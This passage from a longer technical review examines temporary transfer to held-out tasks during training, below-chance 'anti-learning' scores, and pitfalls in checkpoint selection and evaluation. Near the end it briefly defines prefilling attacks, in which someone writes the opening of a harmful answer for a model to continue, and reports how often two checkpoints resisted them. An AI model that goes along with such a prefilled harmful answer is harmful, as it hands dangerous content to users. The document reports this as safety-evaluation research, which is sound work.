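To study similarity, the researchers used a collection of 1,600 training tasks and 225 held-out ones. They represented each example as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and ordered the training examples by their closeness to the test set. Loss on the unseen tasks fell fastest and furthest when training started with the nearest examples. Starting with the farthest gave the worst result, and a random order came in between. Ordering individual examples worked better than ordering whole tasks, so the relevant similarity did not follow task boundaries.

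The most informative comparison is between two runs that both began with the examples farthest from the test set. Their losses stayed close until around step 950, when one run moved on to nearby examples and its loss fell further. He, Ding and colleagues conclude that transfer in instruction tuning is a form of generalisation from similar examples.

Similarity clearly helps, but the experiments don't show what the model learns from the similar examples. Two examples can be close because they share a topic, an answer format or a solution method, and learning any of these can lower the loss. A model might well learn a general rule fastest from examples that resemble the test. The researchers also acknowledge that they used one base model and only a few runs, and that their similarity measures lack a strong theoretical basis.

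### Surface patterns late in training

Large language models don't always follow the order the sceptical view suggests, with cues first and rules later. In the May 2026 blog post *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints on conflict items. In one test, the model sees a few sums whose correct answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, while doing the sum gives 8.

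On this test, OLMo3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Its score fell to 0% at 2.19 trillion and returned to 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ordinary tests changed smoothly during training. One more training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

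Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which kind prevails. In a small follow-up experiment, they continued training on data selected to favour either the pattern or the sum, and the model's behaviour settled on whichever one the data favoured. A model can therefore return to a surface pattern long after it has done the task properly, so a model with low accuracy on conflict items at one checkpoint may already have formed a rule.

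### Early transfer where the cues are missing

The main reply to the sceptical view is that early transfer also appears in experiments that remove these cues. Linear regression tasks contain no words, and the best constant answer is zero. The regression transformer in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* first learned to give this constant answer regardless of the examples, then acquired robust in-context learning, and finally specialised to its training tasks. The constant answer explains only the first stage.

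Closeness to particular training tasks cannot explain the peak either. The memorising solution relies on that closeness, and the transformers in Carroll and colleagues' study outperformed it on new tasks before their performance declined.

The flipped test in Singh and colleagues' picture-labelling experiment rules out the cues in a different way, because the model could not have scored above 50% early on without using the pairings in the input.

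*Dual Process Learning* extends the reply to language, though with less certainty. It reports a short-lived ability with words the model had stored nothing about, but the model did have statistics about the familiar words around them. If an unseen word appears between "the" and "ran", those neighbours alone suggest that it is a noun.

The boundary between a cue and a rule is also less sharp than the sceptical view implies. Image networks that rely on means and covariances are using a cue, because those statistics don't determine what a picture shows. The learner in Turnbull and Simon's regression theory also relies on low-order statistics first, but they give it a procedure that estimates new tasks reasonably well. Learning simple statistics first can therefore produce either a cue or a rule, depending on whether those statistics are enough to solve the whole family of tasks.

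## Why scores fall below chance instead of to chance

A model that forgets how to do a task should end up at chance, because its answers no longer depend on the features that matter. A score reliably below chance needs a different explanation, because it requires information about the question. If a model picks the right one of two answers only 20% of the time, reversing every answer gives 80%. The model must be applying something it has learned to tasks where that gives the wrong answer.

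Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small picture-labelling model that lost its in-context learning. It then scored 50%, or chance, when the labels were arbitrary, because the links it had stored between characters and labels were irrelevant. When the input swapped the trained labels, it scored 0% because those links gave the wrong answer every time.

A below-chance score carries less information when there are more than two options. Ootani's models ended at 14.6% on a question with four possible answers. Someone who ruled out the model's answer and guessed among the other three would be right about 28.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 25% expected by chance.

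### Three exact cases

Suppose a task is a list of three yes-or-no answers, and the model gets two of them and has to predict the third. Of the eight possible lists, the four with an even number of yeses are training tasks, and the four with an odd number are held out.

| Answers shown | Third answer, training task | Third answer, held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| No, no | No | Yes |
| No, yes | Yes | No |
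| Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Yes, yes | No | Yes |

Every possible pair of shown answers occurs in training, always with the same third answer. The held-out tasks show the same pairs but require a different third answer, so a model that performs perfectly on the training tasks scores 0% on the held-out ones. No change of network or training method could raise that score without making the model worse on the training tasks.

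If all four pairs are equally common, held-out accuracy is always 100% minus training accuracy. For example, a model that gets 80% on the training tasks gets 20% on the held-out tasks. Held-out accuracy therefore falls to zero without rising first. An early rise would require something that helps on both sets of tasks, like the cue in the first section's illustration.

A score of 0% can also come from the way a researcher splits the data. Suppose a dataset has ten items, five in each of two classes, and a predictor always names the more common class in its training set. In leave-one-out testing, the researcher holds out one item, trains on the other nine and repeats this for every item. The nine always contain four items of the held-out item's class and five of the other, so the predictor is wrong every time, whatever the items are. If the researcher instead holds out one item of each class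 together, the training set contains four of each and the effect disappears.

More elaborate classifiers can fail in the same way. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets* (Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin, 2020) used all 256 combinations of eight bits, labelled by whether the number of ones was odd. Under leave-one-out testing, a naive Bayes classifier scored 0%. For each class, this classifier multiplies the frequency of the class by the frequency of each of the item's bit values within that class. In the full data, each bit is 1 in exactly half the items of each class, so no single bit helps. Removing one item leaves 127 items of its class and 128 of the other. It also reduces the frequency of each of that item's bit values within its class from 64/128 to 63/127, or 49.6%. All nine factors now slightly favour the wrong class, so the classifier mislabels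 the removed item.

Roadknight and colleagues also tested a small neural network with different numbers of folds, the groups of data held out in turn. The network scored over 90% on unseen data with few folds and well below 50% with many. They recommend suspecting too small a sample when results from different numbers of folds disagree. But using more folds leaves more data for training, so a shortage of data cannot by itself explain the lower score.

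The remaining case is regression with a single training task. The task is a list *w*₁ of *d* coefficients, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each of the *d* input numbers has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. With only one task on its list, the memorising solution always predicts *w*₁·*x*, whatever examples it sees. Leaving out noise, its expected squared error on a fresh task *w* is

E[((w₁ − w)·x)²] = E‖w₁ − w‖² / d = (d + d) / d = 2

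Always answering zero gives an error of E‖w‖²/*d* = 1. The memorising solution has twice that error because the variation of the stored coefficients adds to that of the new ones. A model that had learned only a fraction *s* of the training task, predicting *s* times *w*₁·*x*, would have an average error of (1 − *s*)² on the training task and 1 + *s*² on new ones. Its error on new tasks would therefore rise from the start of training.

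Reversing the predictions doesn't help here, because −*w*₁ also has an expected error of 2. The stored task is unrelated to the new one, whereas in the yes-or-no case the stored answers were the opposite of the right ones. For numerical predictions, a worse-than-chance error may show only that the model makes confident predictions from irrelevant information. If the list of stored tasks is long enough, the memorising solution can use one that resembles the new task, and the solution's error can fall below 1.

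### Anti-learning

Researchers studied systematic below-chance scores long before transformers. Kowalczyk and Chapelle (2005), in *An Analysis of the Anti-learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, examined data on which most learning algorithms do well in training but systematically worse than random on the test set. They call this anti-learning and treat it as a property of the data set, distinct from over-fitting. An over-fitted model has learned accidental details of its training items that are normally useless on new items, whereas in anti-learning what the model has learned is consistently misleading on them.

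The patent application *Data Mining Unlearnable Data Sets* (Kowalczyk, Smola and colleagues, 2008) defines anti-learning more exactly, as a predictor scoring above 0.5 on the training set and below 0.5 on the test set. It also gives a condition under which the effect is perfect for a large class of algorithms that classify an item by its similarity to labelled training items. The condition is that every item is more similar to every item of the other class than to any other item of its own class.

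Kowalczyk (2007), in *Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data*, built data with this property from a game in which gains and losses cancel out. In each round, either one player wins a large amount and the others share the loss, or one player loses a large amount and the others share the gain. The classifier has to tell winning rounds from losing ones. A version with four players is small enough to check by hand:

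| Round | A | B | C | D | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Win |
| B wins | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | Win |
| C loses | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | Loss |
| D loses | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | Loss |

The similarity of two rounds is the sum, over all players, of the product of their entries. It is −4 for two rounds of the same class and +4 for a winning round and a losing round. If the training set contains "A wins" and "C loses", and the classifier gives each new round the class of the more similar training round, it labels "B wins" as a losing round and "D loses" as a winning round. It gets both new rounds wrong even though it classifies both training rounds correctly.

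Kowalczyk proved that a range of similarity-based classifiers get every round wrong if its big winner or loser did not appear in training. The proof also limits the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and these classifiers get at most

nP / π

Here *n* is the number of training rounds, *P* is the probability of the most likely big winner or loser, and π is the share of the rarer class. With 200 equally likely winners and losers and two equal classes, the limit is *n*/100, so a classifier trained on ten rounds cannot score above 0.1. Above 50 rounds, the limit exceeds 0.5 and no longer guarantees a below-chance score. In experiments with 100 potential winners and 100 potential losers, the classifiers got almost every answer wrong after small training sets and generalised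 normally after large ones. Like the dipping curves in the first section, these results come from separate learners trained on different amounts of data.

The four rounds in the table form a square whose opposite corners have the same class. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, where the answer is "true" if exactly one of two inputs is true. Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013), in *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates*, use it as the simplest example of anti-learning. They claim that any algorithm trained on three of the four corners will get the fourth wrong, but an algorithm that assumed the answer depended on whether the number of true inputs was odd or even would get it right. A straight-line classifier that fits the other three corners must fail. An algorithm that copies the nearest corner must also fail, because both neighbours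 have the opposite answer. So failure on XOR depends on what the algorithm assumes about corners it hasn't seen, whereas in the case with three yes-or-no answers, every algorithm that fits the training tasks fails.

A 12-input version had 4,096 combinations. A neural network trained on most of the data scored about 90% on the test set. With less data, its score fell below 50%, and with very little it returned to about 50%. The score was below chance only in the middle of the range, when the network had enough data to learn something but too little to learn the right thing.

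The evidence for anti-learning in natural data is weaker. Kowalczyk used the activity of 9,857 genes in biopsies from 25 patients with oesophageal cancer to predict who would respond to treatment. The algorithms' average scores, including those of decision trees and neural networks, were below chance. Kowalczyk suspects a biological cause, partly because the results resemble those from the artificial game. But the repeated splits all use the same 25 patients, so agreement between splits or algorithms is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups of patients.

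The colorectal study had 462 patients and tested five algorithms on separating two intermediate stages of the disease. Their average test accuracy was between 43% and 47%, depending on how the researchers split the data, while accuracy on the training data was 80% to 98%. A neural network trained on random numbers scored about 50% on its test set, which is evidence against a simple fault in the procedure. Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues raised accuracy to as much as 58.5% by reversing the answers, but they chose which algorithm to reverse by looking at the test scores, so that figure is probably too high.

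Kowalczyk proposes making the reversal automatic. The program holds out some of the training data, checks whether the classifier scores below chance on it, and reverses the classifier if it does. This works only if the held-out data behave like the eventual test data. In the yes-or-no case, checking on new examples of the training tasks would not reveal the problem, because the model answers those perfectly.

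### A below-chance period before success

Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia's scores on name completion fell below chance and then recovered within a single training run. In their example, the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John", the name that appears twice. The model with 160 million weights fell to a low of 31.7% at step 2,000, while its loss on ordinary text was still falling. The models with 410 million and 1 billion weights fell to 29.3% and 36.3%.

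A score of 31.7% on 300 prompts is more than six standard errors below 50%, although the prompts share names and sentence patterns and so aren't fully independent. The stronger evidence is that all nine further runs fell below chance, with lowest scores between 14.7% and 36.3%. Because picking the lowest checkpoint can exaggerate a dip, Dahiya and Blondin also picked it using one set of names and tested it on another, and they got the same checkpoint. The score on prompts with new names and new sentence patterns was 34.2%. On 34 sentences they wrote by hand with more varied wording, the smallest model got 2.9% right.

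These percentages describe a choice between two names, but at the low point the model's most likely next word is neither name on almost 99% of prompts. It gives "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%.

To find out where the wrong preference came from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal values at one word of the sentence with random values of the same overall size. They measured the effect on the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. The unmodified 160M model had an average difference of −0.75 at step 2,000 and +3.79 at the end of training.

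| Word whose internal values they replaced | Change at step 2,000 | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John" | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary" | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Word after the first "John" | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Only the effect at the second "John" changes sign between the early model and the finished one. Disrupting the values there makes the early model's average preference correct but ruins the finished model's performance. Values from a similar sentence with a different second name have almost the same effect as random ones, so the change doesn't depend on inserting another name. The experiment locates information that is harmful early and useful later, but doesn't identify it.

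### Copying before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin trace the wrong preference to attention heads that copy names from earlier in the sentence. In the 160M model, they selected 21 of the 144 heads using a separate set of sentences. They then replaced the output of those heads with its average over sentences in which no name appears twice, which raised the logit difference by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model, less than the deficits of about 0.70 and 0.54 measured in the main test. The selected heads therefore seem to explain only part of the failure in the larger models.

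To test whether the heads copy names, they replaced only the information that the heads read at the first "John" with that of another name. In the 160M model, the score for "John" fell by 2.03 and the score for the substituted name rose by 2.26. This shift to the new name would not be expected if the heads merely responded to repetition.

They also tested whether the model raises a name's score further when it detects that the name has appeared twice. If it does, two mentions should raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, but in every model they raised it by less. The early model does contain information about whether a name has appeared before, but this information was apparently already helping a little, since removing more and more of it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to as little as 23.0%.

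The finished 160M model has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 2,000, this head directs only 0.9% of its attention from the last word to the second "John". That share rises to 85% at step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. In a separately trained model with more frequent checkpoints, the copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, but a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only from step 6,000.

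Dahiya and Blondin then copied the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the model at its low point, leaving all other weights unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the final improvement in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 31.7% | 68.7% | 35% |
| 410M | 29.3% | 89.3% | 68% |
| 1B | 36.3% | 81.0% | 41% |

Copying in eight randomly chosen heads instead had far less effect, between −5% and 11% of the final improvement. Making the early head's output 16 times as strong raised the 160M model's accuracy only to 36.3%, so the early head was not a weaker version of the final one. Suppression is also only part of the solution, since at the end of training, accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99% in the three models when the suppressing head's output was replaced by its average.

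This evidence is unusually direct because it identifies both what the model wrongly applied and part of what it lacked. It also shows that a dip below chance can come before a model learns a rule, as well as after it loses one. At step 2,000, the model copied names but had not yet learned when copying is wrong. It later answered correctly with new names and sentence patterns. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, but they do not know why copying develops first. Suppressing copying may become useful only once the model copies, or the order may come from the training text.

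### Training with unseen names

To see how the amount of relevant training affects the dip, Dahiya and Blondin trained small eight-layer models on encyclopaedia text for 40,000 steps. They replaced a fixed share of the text sequences with name-completion sentences, then tested the models on the names in those sentences and on names the sentences never used. The tests used the same sentence patterns as training, so the unseen names are new examples of a training task rather than a held-out task.

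| Share of name-completion sentences | Low point on unseen names | Final score, unseen names | Final score, training names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 30% | No fall below the starting score | 75.7% | 100% |

The dips in the 5% and 15% conditions are weak evidence. With 300 test prompts, 45.7% is only about 1.5 standard errors below chance, and the lowest of many noisy scores will usually be below 50% even without a real dip. Ootani's withdrawn early peak came from picking out the highest score in the same way. All three runs in each of these conditions fell below chance and then recovered, but picking out the lowest score could produce that pattern too. In the 30% condition, the models were already above chance at the first test after training began, so the tests could have missed a very brief dip.

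The result is much clearer for the model that never saw the added sentences. It finished training at 28.3%, still far below chance. Ordinary text had taught it a pattern that gives the wrong answer on this test, but had not taught it the exception.

More practice also did not always improve transfer. The model with the most added sentences (30%) was perfect on the training names but did worse on new ones than the models with 5% or 15%. The added sentences came from a pool of 4,000, so the 30% model saw each one about 96 times on average, compared with 16 times for the 5% model. The extra repetition may have led the model to memorise particular names, though Dahiya and Blondin did not test this.

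They then reduced the conflict to its simplest form. A model sees three symbols and usually has to repeat the last one, so *x*, *y*, *z* gives *z*. But if the last symbol is the same as the first, the right answer is the middle one, so *a*, *b*, *a* gives *b*. Between 90% and 98% of the training examples followed the copying rule. A model that has learned only to copy gets every exception wrong, whereas random guessing would get 1% or 2% right. All ten models fell below that level at some point, but this is weak evidence because chance is so close to zero. More informatively, nine of the ten also showed the reversal found in Pythia, in which changing the repeated symbol helped the model at first and harmed it later.

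Recovery isn't guaranteed. Two further models trained only on web text leaned towards the repeated name for much of training. After 105,000 and 200,000 steps, neither had developed the strong correct preference of the finished Pythia models.

### From above chance to below it

Pythia's name-completion score starts near chance, so its fall does not show early transfer turning into systematic error. Excluding the sudden collapses of large models late in training, a limited search found four experiments in which accuracy on the same test fell from above chance to below it. Only one of the four tested a task that the researchers had kept out of training.

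| Test | Chance | Early score | Later score | Kept out of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture labels swapped in the input | 50% | Above 50% | 0% | Yes |
| Images with the pixel statistics of a particular class | 10% | Up to about 40% | Often below 10% | New kind of input, familiar classes |
| Sums with false training answers | 12.5% | Near 100% | Near 0% | No |
| Recalling one of two stated facts | 50% | 56.7% | 8.3%, then 91.7% | No |

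The last row comes from another experiment by Dahiya and Blondin. The model reads the capitals of two places and then has to repeat the capital of the first. Its accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end of training. The deep dip and recovery are clear, but this is a poor example of lost transfer because the early score is only slightly above chance. Li and Sreedhar's test of sentence endings might also belong in the table, but its chance level is unclear.

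The picture-labelling result is therefore the best example of the full sequence. The regression experiments add less evidence than you would expect from their number. At moderate task diversity, Wurgaft and colleagues' models got worse on new tasks as they memorised, but not necessarily worse than always answering zero. Whether a model falls below that baseline depends on how well the memorised tasks happen to match the new ones.

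## How temporary transfer misleads evaluation

If transfer is temporary, the result of a test depends on when a researcher runs it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues ended their picture-labelling runs near the peak of in-context learning, so they had no evidence from those runs that it would fade. A researcher who had only the final checkpoint of a much longer run could wrongly conclude that the model had never learned to use the examples in its input. Timing can also change the estimate of how many training tasks a model needs, as it did in the modular-arithmetic experiments of He, Doshi and colleagues.

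The early and late scores can both be accurate. A high score at the peak means that the model could do the held-out tasks at that point in training, but it doesn't show how the model did them or whether it will keep the ability. Nor can we tell from a low final score alone whether the model could do the tasks earlier.

### One training run, three conclusions

In *AdaptEvo*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to moderate online posts. The model reads a post and the rules, can look up further evidence, and then labels the post as "pass" or as a type of violation. To compare with their own method, they trained two models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model attempts each case several times and learns from the attempts that earn the most reward. The reward depended mainly on agreement with a human reviewer's label. They trained one model on all 3,395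 training cases and the other on only the 1,968 with the clearest labels.

They then tested checkpoints on posts from a later period, when the rules had changed and there were new review queues. The table gives the percentage of labels that were exactly correct and the percentage of decisions between "pass" and "violation" that were correct.

| Training cases and measure | Starting model | Step 10 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
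|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, exact label | 53.3 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 51.9 |
| All cases, pass or violation | 65.9 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Clearest cases only, exact label | 53.3 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Clearest cases only, pass or violation | 65.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 65.5 |

Someone who tested the first run only at step 10 would report that training had improved transfer. At step 40 they would report no effect, and at step 60 they would report harm.

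The decline was not visible in the training record. Average reward rose between early and late training, from 0.614 to 0.624 in the first run and from 0.711 to 0.755 in the second. On posts from the training period, the first run's final checkpoint still beat the starting model on both measures. However, the changes in the table are small, and Wan and colleagues trained only once on each set of cases and do not claim statistical significance. Their own method, which also rewarded sound reasoning, reached 55.2% exact labels at step 60, so the decline was not inevitable.

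The baseline here is the model before moderation training, not chance. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in a queue with four possible labels, such as one the paper describes. A model that falls from 53.3% to 51.9% has lost only a little of its earlier ability. A score below chance would mean that the model was misapplying something it had learned, as the last section explained, but a score below the starting model's doesn't imply this.

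Transfer can also fall below the baseline when the weights never change. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, studied "self-evolving" agents, which write notes or instructions for themselves after each task and use them in later ones. Each agent completed five episodes of simulated trading and could revise its notes after each one. The baseline was an agent that used the same language model but kept no notes. Agents using a method called SkillOpt scored 0.763 points above the baseline on new episodes similar to those they had learned from, but 0.273 below it when the market data looked different or the opponents changed. Agents using another method, SkillGrad, scored 0.555 above and 0.383 below.

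These scores come from the end of the five episodes, so they show a gap between familiar and changed conditions but not whether transfer was better earlier. A third method, SkillBoost, beat the baseline in both conditions, but by much less in the changed one.

### What happens between checkpoints

Tests at the beginning and end of training miss an ability that appears and disappears in between. Suppose a model transfers for 5,000 steps, and a researcher tests it every 50,000 steps without knowing when that period falls. The chance that a test falls within the period is one in ten.

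In *EBench*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to control simulated robots and tested each at 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. One model, XVLA, had a setback on the test set but had recovered by the last checkpoint. Because the checkpoints were up to 100,000 steps apart, the results cannot show when the setback began or whether the other models had setbacks between tests. The test used unseen objects, backgrounds and wordings for tasks the models had trained on, so it doesn't measure transfer to held-out tasks.

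The sharpest swings appear in Wen and colleagues' test of whether a model continues a pattern or does a sum. OLMo3 32B's score fell from 81% to 0% and recovered within 40 billion training tokens. A researcher who tested only the checkpoints before and after the drop would see almost no change, and one who tested only the checkpoint at 0% would conclude that the model could not do the task.

Wen and colleagues tested the main ordinary explanations for such swings. General instability is unlikely, because scores on ten common datasets changed smoothly, and so is optimisation noise, because one further training step made almost no difference. The model also couldn't fail by answering in the wrong format, since the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to fixed answers. All the checkpoints came from a stage of training with randomly shuffled data, so a planned change in the data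 was not the cause.

Accuracy can exaggerate small changes in this test. Every question contains the same temptation, so a slight shift in the balance between the pattern and the sum could flip all the answers at once, as in the first section's illustration. The researchers therefore also plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting one. This difference swung too, so accuracy alone is unlikely to have created the effect. But probabilities can change steeply when two answers are nearly tied, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities would be a stricter check.

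The work appeared as a research post in May 2026 and as a preprint in September. It covers two families of models, and its explanation, that circuits compete, remains a hypothesis. The pattern it reports also differs from transient transfer, because OLMo3 repeatedly lost and regained the ability. A low score at OLMo3's last checkpoint would therefore be poor evidence that the model had permanently lost the ability.

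### The best of fifty guesses

Evaluators can look for a temporary peak in transfer by testing many checkpoints, but the highest of many noisy scores usually overestimates that checkpoint's true performance.

Suppose a test has 100 two-choice questions and the model guesses every answer. Its expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If 50 checkpoints guess independently, the highest of their scores will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean:

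50 + 2.25 × 5 ≈ 61

So the best checkpoint should score about 61% even though no checkpoint has learned anything. The probability that at least one of 50 guessers scores that high is about 59%. For a single guesser it is less than 2%, which is why the score would look convincing on its own.

If the researcher tests the highest-scoring checkpoint on 100 new questions, its expected score is 50%, because its earlier lead was due to luck. The lowest of the 50 scores will be about 39% on average, so a researcher who picks out both extremes could mistake noise for a rise above chance and a fall below it.

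A longer test reduces the error. With 1,000 questions, the best of 50 guessers would average about 53.6%. Real checkpoints are also less independent than this example assumes, since neighbouring ones have similar weights and tend to give similar answers. If the 50 scores were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the expected maximum on 100 questions would be about 58%. But researchers often try several prompts, training settings and random seeds as well, which gives them more scores to choose from.

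### Why choosing a checkpoint uses up the test

If a researcher uses a held-out task to choose among 50 checkpoints, that task influences which weights they keep. Its score then no longer measures performance on an independent task, so the researcher needs other tasks for the final test.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied how well researchers can pick the best checkpoint when fine-tuning language models on mathematics and common-sense questions. Across 75 training runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. This gap may overstate the benefit of careful selection because part of it may be luck. The checkpoint that scores best on a limited set of questions need not be the best on new ones.

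To measure how much checkpoint selection helps, the researchers chose checkpoints using a separate set of about 300 questions. Across 60 mathematics runs, the checkpoint that was most accurate on those questions beat the final one by an average of 0.01 points on new questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. The checkpoint with the lowest loss scored an average of 0.70 points below the final one. Checkpoints can therefore differ noticeably even when researchers have no reliable way to identify the better ones.

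*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) takes the usual precaution of choosing a checkpoint on 150 development items and fixing that choice before testing the checkpoint on 945 others.

Claims about held-out tasks need a further precaution, because testing on new questions from the same task removes luck with particular questions, but the chosen checkpoint may still suit that task better than others. The swings that Wen and colleagues found show how specific this advantage can be. In one of their tests, the examples in the input reverse the usual labels, so that a favourable review counts as negative. Checkpoints that did well on one dataset also tended to do well on paraphrased versions of it. The correlation was only 0.43 between two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets. A checkpoint chosen for its score on reviews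 would probably do well on reworded reviews, but the researcher could infer almost nothing from that score about how it would do on topic datasets.

Considering more candidates can make the problem worse. When Lin and colleagues let an agent choose from four revisions of its notes instead of one, its score on similar episodes rose by 0.186, but its score under changed conditions fell by 1.463. The best of the four revisions was better than the single one, but the agent's selection rule often did not pick it.

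### How much evidence five tasks provide

Suppose a model scores 40% on each of five held-out tasks where chance is 50%. Each task has 1,000 questions, so if the questions are independent, each score is more than six standard errors below chance. A researcher can be confident that the model does worse than guessing on these five tasks.

The usual claim is broader, that the model tends to fall below chance on tasks of this kind. For that claim, each task counts as one observation, because all its questions share the same rule and often the same misleading cue, and the model tends to get them wrong together. Adding a thousand questions to one task would make its score more precise but wouldn't show how the model does on another task.

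A sign test makes this concrete. It asks how surprising the result would be if every task were equally likely to end above or below chance. The probability that all five land on the same side is

2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625

The probability is doubled because five scores above chance would have been just as surprising. The result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, however many questions each task contains. Six scores out of six below chance would give 0.031. If one of the five scores had been above chance, the probability would rise to 0.375.

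A sign test does not account for how far each score is from 50%. A test on the average task score could give a much smaller *p*-value if the five scores were nearly equal, but with so few tasks it would depend heavily on the assumption that task scores are roughly normally distributed. Both tests require the tasks to be reasonably independent, so five rewordings of one task provide little more evidence than the original.

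### Averages that hide opposite changes

Researchers often average a model's scores on held-out tasks, and this average can stay flat while the individual scores change a lot. For example, a model might start at 50% on two tasks, then rise to 90% on one and fall to 10% on the other. Its average stays at 50%, so a researcher who plots only the average will report that training had no effect on transfer. The average can also be misleading for the first section's illustrative model, if half the held-out questions follow the training rule and half reverse it. The average then falls from 75% to 50%, the same as guessing, although the model ends up always right on one half and always wrong on the other.

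Less extreme cases are harder to spot. SkillOpt, one of the note-writing methods that Lin and colleagues tested, had an overall gain of 0.551 over the baseline, which hides its loss under changed conditions. Summaries of their forgetting test can also mislead, because which method looks better depends on whether the summary reports how often performance declined or the average size of the decline. After unrelated learning, SkillOpt's performance on an earlier skill declined in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the baseline. When performance did decline, SkillOpt lost 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the baseline.

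Averaging over training runs carries the same risk when the runs peak at different times. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), one run's average accuracy on four agent benchmarks peaked at 50.04% at step 600 and fell to 45.11% by step 1,396. Two other runs scored highest at step 1,396. Held-out loss was lowest near step 600 in all three runs, so using it to decide when to stop would have worked well for the first run but poorly for the other two.

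### The case for keeping an early checkpoint

A user who needs a model that handles new tasks can still stop training early and keep a checkpoint that does so. The saved weights do not change, so the checkpoint keeps this ability even if more training would have reduced it. The later decline matters to someone studying what training produces.

Some evidence suggests that an earlier checkpoint can also be a better starting point for further training. Wen and colleagues used their small tests to select two OLMo3 32B checkpoints, one with consistently high scores at 4.5 trillion tokens and one with consistently low scores at 4.9 trillion. They gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier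 checkpoint resisted 53% of prefilling attacks and the later one resisted 21%. In a prefilling attack, someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

Because the researchers selected these checkpoints on one set of tests and evaluated them on others, luck with the selection questions cannot explain the difference. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also did better than several nearby checkpoints and the final one. But the result comes from a few checkpoints in a single pre-training run, and the researchers chose the main pair for its contrast.

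Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report a similar advantage in a smaller model. After instruction tuning, the version of OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion.

A user who keeps an early checkpoint still needs to test it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. If those tasks resemble the ones the model will be used for, the user doesn't have to show that it has learned a general rule. A model that succeeds by relying on a cue will keep succeeding as long as the cue gives the right answers, though further training could end that success sooner.

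## Tests that tell a learned rule from temporary transfer

A high score on held-out tasks at one checkpoint does not show whether the model is using a rule, whether it will keep using it, or whether the rule covers the whole family of tasks. If the score later falls, that shows only that the ability did not last. The model may have had a rule at the peak and lost it, as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues' picture-labelling model did. If the score stays high, the model may be relying on a cue that keeps working, and even a lasting rule may cover only part of the family. Researchers therefore need several tests, most of which distinguish between only some of the four views.

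### Several splits, with familiar and new inputs

If a researcher divides the tasks only once, the held-out tasks may happen to closely resemble the training tasks, so it is safer to divide them at random several times and train a new model each time. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) divides tasks based on mathematical properties into two pools of 16. Some models train on the first pool and are tested on the second, while others do the reverse. With five training-set sizes and three repetitions in each direction, this makes 30 models. The paper reports the spread across repetitions rather than across individual questions. Each repetition changes both the division of tasks and the model's random initialisation, so the spread cannot show which matters more.

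The researcher should also test held-out tasks on both familiar and new inputs, as in the four-way split described earlier for modular arithmetic. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained transformers on modular arithmetic. With 256 or 512 training tasks, the models did well on held-out tasks with familiar inputs, whether they had trained on 30% or 80% of the possible inputs. They succeeded with new inputs in fewer conditions, and with one of the two training methods they did so only when trained on the largest shares of inputs. Testing only familiar inputs would therefore have overstated what the models could do.

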